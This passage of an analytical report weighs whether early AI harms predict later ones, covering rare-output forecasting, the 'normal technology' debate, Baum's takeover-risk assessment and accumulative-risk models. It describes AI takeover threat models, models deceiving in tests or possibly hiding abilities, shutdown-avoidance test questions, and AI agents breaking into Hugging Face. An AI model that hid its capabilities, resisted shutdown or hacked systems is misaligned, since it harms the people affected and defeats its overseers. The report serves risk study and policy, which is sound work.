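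The risk from precursors is also heavy-tailed in practice. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade from 2015. Two of the 74, both of which began when a plant lost its outside power supply, accounted for about 65% of the total calculated risk. The number of AI incidents in a database may likewise be a poor measure of danger, because a few incidents could account for most of the risk.

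The method would be hard to copy for AI, mainly because AI has no equivalent of the plant model. A reactor has a limited set of pumps, valves and generators, and engineers have measured how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps between a chatbot's answer and a disaster. No one can say whether the break-in at Hugging Face had a 39% or a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a billion-dollar loss.

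Even without numbers, we can ask what kept each event from becoming worse. At the nuclear plant in 1975 it was equipment and people, while in the 2023 tests of AI agents it was often the model's own incompetence. A plant's spare generator will probably still be there next year, but the models' incompetence might not last, because AI developers were working hard to make them more competent.

### Forecasting rare answers before release

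*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower problem where calculation is possible. A developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, then releases it to people who ask billions. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can still happen many times after release, just as OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users showing signs of suicidal planning amounts to more than a million people a week.

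The method depends on the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random. It may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular question produces the bad answer its elicitation probability. This gives them something to measure even when every answer in an ordinary test is harmless. The forecast has five steps:

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 questions of the kind that people will ask after release.
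2. Estimate each question's elicitation probability, p, by asking it many times or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p into the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare a score that high is among the questions.
5. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

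The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of a few simple patterns even when the rest do not. The forecast therefore uses only the questions closest to failure.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results from much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions was too low 72% of the time. How often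 forecasts are too low matters more for safety than the average error, because a low forecast could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. When the researchers asked models multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were closer, off by about five percentage points on average. However, a model's answers to these questions may not match what it would do with real tools.

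The study also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single question is likely to produce a dangerous answer. Suppose each question in a large set has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so. Testing 1,000 of them once each would have a 1% chance of revealing the problem. After release, a million such questions would almost certainly produce at least one dangerous answer, and about ten on average.

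The longest forecasts covered three powers of ten, for example from 100 questions to 100,000. A forecast from 1,000 test questions to the 165 billion messages of ChatGPT's first year would have to cover more than eight. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend that far, but they had no way to check. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models. To use the method, someone also has to name the bad behaviour in advance. The method predicts only a model's answers, and a person or a computer would still have to act on those answers before they hurt anyone.

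Its most serious limit is that it assumes people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. Attackers try a new approach when one fails, and ordinary users find uses that nobody tested. If the testers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had mostly held short conversations, a forecast based on those would have missed the behaviour that Microsoft blamed on long ones, however far it was extrapolated.

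## Whether early use predicts later harm

Any forecast based on early use depends on how a technology's harms grow. If they grow in proportion to the number of users, ChatGPT's first year is a fair guide to later ones. It is a poor guide if the worst harms require abilities the early systems lacked, or if small harms build up for decades before causing a major failure. Each of these three accounts of AI's harms has serious defenders and fits an uneventful 2023, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

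### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control with the usual methods, such as regulation and engineering, not that it is unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from people adopting those products. They argue that most benefits and harms come with adoption, which is slow even when methods improve quickly.

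Researchers collected about 50 uses of software that informs decisions with serious consequences by predicting what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, because complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who needs the warning before prescribing them.

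Narayanan and Kapoor argue that early use predicts later harm fairly well, because people won't trust a system with large jobs until it has worked well in small ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put one like it in charge of something important.

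They think self-driving cars are an example of this process. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive and is still in business.

Social media companies, by contrast, adopted recommendation algorithms with little regard for safety, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that people can usually trace a crash to the car but can rarely trace a social harm to a news feed. Many of the dispersed harms of ChatGPT's first year were also hard to trace. The Turkish pupils who learned less didn't notice, and a copywriter can't prove why a client stopped writing to her. So even if slow adoption protects people from disasters, it may do little about harms whose victims can't identify the cause. Narayanan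 and Kapoor largely accept this, writing that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance and job losses in particular occupations matter much more than catastrophe.

Rapid adoption of AI for highly consequential tasks would be evidence against their account. They had seen no examples by 2025 and called the adoption rate a key figure to watch. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

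In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and charity canvassers. These results weaken the prediction about persuasion but don't refute it. People give up nothing by changing an opinion about a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to charity experiments because people often donate voluntarily.

### The replies

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting, so a change that begins slowly can still be unlike any before it.

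The essay also disputes the comparison with electricity and the personal computer, and suggests smartphones, search engines and social media instead, which spread in years rather than decades. The choice of comparison largely determines how long people expect adjustment to take: about 40 years if AI is like electricity, perhaps ten if it is like smartphones. The essay argues that AI may belong in a new category because it imitates human thought, while earlier tools assisted it. That could be right, but then earlier technologies provide no basis for estimating how long adjustment will take.

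The essay's most useful example is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because speed is decisive, and expect people working with AI to stay ahead of AI alone in most other fields. The essay's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, which doesn't depend on speed, yet where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before an AI system reached about 90%. This is a good reason to doubt that human ability sets a general limit on what AI can do, but it is weaker evidence about how soon a hospital or a court would let an AI system make decisions.

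*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, objects more directly that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Like the surveys of workers, this figure shows how many people use the tool but not how much they rely on it.

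The reply's other example concerns the idea that small failures keep a system out of larger jobs. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI briefly took it down, and people went on asking it for facts after it returned. The AI Futures Project also says the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model at once. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so the two sides don't directly debate that subject.

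The break-in at Hugging Face supports the objection. Those agents were still in a developer's test, so no institution had gradually trusted them with more important work. The criminals who used ARTEX didn't need an institution's approval either. Slow diffusion is probably a good guide to how courts and hospitals adopt AI, and to any harm that depends on their decisions. It offers much less protection from attackers, or from accidents inside AI companies.

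### What electricity and computers showed

The history of electricity also suggests limits to what anyone can learn from a technology's first year. The economic historian Paul David studied why electric power took so long to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the benefits remained hard to find in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained them.

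Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 15 years after the IBM PC was released.

Edison's station opened in New York in 1882. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, the first year of ChatGPT corresponds to 1883 and late 2026 to 1886. Someone judging electricity in 1883 could have seen some lamps in lower Manhattan, but would have learned almost nothing about its later use on assembly lines. The lack of a clear effect of AI on national employment in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about its effect in 2040.

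But these examples show delays in benefits, and harm can occur without the same changes. A factory has to reorganise before electricity makes it much more productive, but a swindler can start using voice cloning immediately. The delay is more relevant to effects that also depend on firms reorganising, such as the loss of entry-level jobs.

Some harms take even longer to appear than benefits. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous gases in refrigerators, and they were safe for the people who used them. In 1974, two chemists warned that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A first-year review would have been favourable and accurate about the effects it could measure, but those would not have included damage to the ozone layer.

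### Missing abilities

On another account, the danger arrives with abilities the early systems lacked. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) applied this account to the most extreme fear of 2023, that an AI system might seize control of the world and kill everyone. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took six abilities that earlier writers thought a takeover might need, added dangerous goals, and compared this list with what researchers had observed in the models of the time.

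| Characteristic | What a takeover may need | What Baum found |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A system that increases its own abilities | Models that improved by practising on their own answers, in narrow subjects |
| Strategizing | Plans for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Failure at basic planning |
| Social manipulation | People who help it, knowingly or not | Some skill at deception in games and tests |
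| Hacking | Break-ins that serve the system's own goals | A useful tool for human hackers |
| Technology research | New technologies it develops by itself | Help for human scientists, with some invented results |
| Economic productivity | Income, or an economy that no longer needs people | Gains for workers, but unreliable output |
| Dangerous goals | Aims that would end in catastrophe | Unresolved |

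In Baum's model, the risk is the probability that a system could take over, which depends on the six abilities, multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe would follow if it could. He put no numbers into the formula, but he judged the first probability to be low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time, mainly because they planned badly. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. It produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". GPT-4 clearly failed, but the test is narrow because it has more to do with word order than with outwitting an opponent.

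Baum gave three reasons for not putting the probability of a takeover at zero. The models might have had abilities nobody had found, a takeover might require less than the list suggests, or the models might have been hiding what they could do. The last possibility is hard to rule out for any AI system, so it isn't a reason to worry about the 2023 models in particular.

A single missing ability can keep the risk of a disaster close to zero. Suppose a disaster requires six abilities, and a system has a 90% chance of being good enough at each of five but only a 1% chance at the sixth. If the chances are independent, the system has about a 0.6% chance of being good enough at all six. Raising the sixth chance to 50% raises the total to about 30%. Someone who watched only for disasters would have seen almost nothing before the change, even though five of the six abilities were nearly in place.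 Baum warns that the real relationship is more complicated because, for instance, skill at manipulating people also helps with hacking.

At least three entries in the table have since changed. Baum thought language models would need further abilities to carry out attacks autonomously rather than just help hackers, and OpenAI's agents have since done so at Hugging Face. Mythos Preview's simulated attacks took more planning than GPT-4 could manage, and AI is now more persuasive than expert human persuaders. None of this is close to a takeover, but Baum's finding of a large gap was reasonable in 2024 and is now out of date for hacking.

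That is consistent with his advice. He thought the risk from later models was probably low too, because of what he saw as basic limits of the technology, but he told readers not to rely on any one expert's opinion, including his. He recommended watching for growth in the listed abilities and preparing stricter measures, such as a halt to further development, in case it happened.

The threshold account would be less plausible if abilities kept rising for years without a rise in serious harm. The closest test so far is in biology, where models now outscore virologists on written questions and no known attack has followed. This is weak evidence against the account, because so few people attempt biological attacks.

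For dispersed harm, the account already does badly. As Hoffmann's incidents showed, a program needn't be powerful to hurt people. Another essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, "AGI is not a milestone", goes further and denies that any threshold of ability will bring sudden effects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system roughly as able as people at most mental work.)

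Some of this disagreement is about the word "sudden". The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no jumps but is still too steep to ski down. Progress that fast would look much like a sudden jump to someone who checks once a year.

### Harms that add up

Both of these accounts treat dispersed harm and catastrophe as largely separate problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that dispersed harm can lead to catastrophe. It distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. The decisive route is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms, such as disinformation, discrimination and lost privacy, gradually weaken society's resilience until a shock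 causes an irreversible collapse.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms recorded in 2023 could be early contributions to a catastrophe. She compares the process with climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total, and with the build-up of nuclear weapons. Carbon dioxide accumulates because it stays in the air for a very long time, but a growing nuclear arsenal raises the chance of a war that would itself be abrupt, which is closer to the decisive route.

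Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose that each year AI does ten units of damage to a country's institutions, and the country repairs a fixed share of the existing damage.

| Share repaired each year | Damage after 1 year | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A tenth | 10 | 65 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The three countries look identical after one year, and observers can tell which of them is in trouble only in later years. Even a perfect record of harm in 2023 therefore could not have tested the accumulative account.

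In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) adds a way for the repairs to fail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks the idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of its parts, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no machine pursues one goal without limit, which Narayanan and Kapoor could mostly accept.

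The interaction happens mainly because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality breed unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- The rich can buy protection from many of the harms, so the people with the most power have the least reason to act.
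- False information makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Each of these lowers the share of damage that a society repairs, so a country could start in the table's first row and move towards the last.

From there, Bales sees three paths to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competition could push companies and governments to hand one decision after another to AI systems, until nobody could take them back. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have stopped. He calls all three speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve study.

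Bales deliberately leaves out interactions that reduce harm because he is interested in how things could go very wrong. That is reasonable for his purpose, but those interactions could determine whether things do go very wrong. He mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and something like this has already happened on a small scale. Fake nudes led to new criminal laws, deaths led to lawsuits and changes in ChatGPT, and OpenAI paused training after the break-in. These repairs came late, their effects are uncertain, and they mostly followed harms that made the news. Damage that nobody notices, such as a year of weaker mathematics lessons, does not get repaired.

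Evidence that one AI harm had measurably hampered the response to another would support the polycrisis model. If harms increased for a decade while trust in government and the capacity of public services held steady, that would count against it. The model's weakness is that either result would be hard to interpret, so a decade could pass without a clear answer. For example, few Slovaks trusted their government even before the fake recording of 2023, so a later fall in trust could have had many causes.

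Narayanan and Kapoor find Kasirzadeh's account close to their own, but say it still relies heavily on deliberate attackers, whereas they worry about ordinary companies and governments pursuing their interests. They also doubt that such harms would ever become existential.

### Whether good forecasters can settle it

The evidence doesn't yet show which account is right, and neither do forecasters' track records so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same people answered questions about the next few years and about the rest of the century. Those who did better on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

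On the questions about AI itself, both groups underestimated progress, but the experts, who were more worried, underestimated it less. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

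This is weak evidence in favour of the experts, because there were only four questions and they overlap. Anyone who underestimated progress in mathematics would have got at least two wrong. Someone who predicts test scores correctly may also still be wrong about deaths. The three accounts differ mostly on what happens after a model improves, so a superforecaster who was wrong about the medal could still be right that institutions will adapt.

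### The dispute over attention

People have to decide what to worry about first while it remains unsettled whether early use predicts later harm. Critics such as Bender and Hanna argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Their argument depends on attention being limited, and on concern about catastrophe taking it from present harms rather than from unrelated topics.

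For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

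The experiments are good evidence that people don't divide a fixed amount of worry between dangers. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because they didn't measure how parliamentary committees divide their limited sitting days or how foundations divide their limited money.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the distraction argument and two others, including the claim about checkpoints made by Richards and colleagues. The distraction argument concerns how much people should talk about extinction and has no bearing on how likely extinction is, since a real danger can also be a distraction. Baum similarly says that present harms deserve attention, but that this doesn't mean takeover deserves none. He adds that a careful finding of low risk would give people a firmer basis for turning to other problems.

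The more serious conflict is between remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and so worsen the harms they expect. Making models widely available would do the reverse. A government can pay attention to both dangers, but it can't restrict a model and also allow its wide release. Some measures, such as requiring companies to be more open about their systems, help in either case. If Kasirzadeh's account is right, reducing today's harms would also be a way to prevent a catastrophe, which would narrow the dispute.

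### Acting before the proof

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio wrote for about 30 governments, called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, they may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it, especially if AI abilities improve suddenly.

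Acting early can create serious risks. In 2023 the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on training new large models, which states would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Baum objected that such a policy could increase the risk of nuclear war, since the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. He thought such extreme measures might not be justified, because the models of the time were so far from being able to take over.

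How much a government risks by waiting depends on which account is right. If institutions adopt AI slowly, it risks little by waiting a few years, because the evidence will arrive before most of the harm. If danger comes with a new ability, the evidence and the harm may arrive together. If harms accumulate, there may never be a point when the evidence is clearly sufficient.

It also depends on whether waiting produces better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. They contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which observation cannot settle. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI is more like nuclear war. Both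 comparisons seem partly right. Tests can establish whether a given model can hack a network, but not what thousands of people and companies will do with it.

One compromise is to agree in advance how to respond to a particular warning, then act when it appears. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when they tightened their protections against biological misuse before any attack and without proof that one was possible.

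Such a plan works only if someone recognises the warning, and OpenAI failed to act on several before the break-in at Hugging Face.
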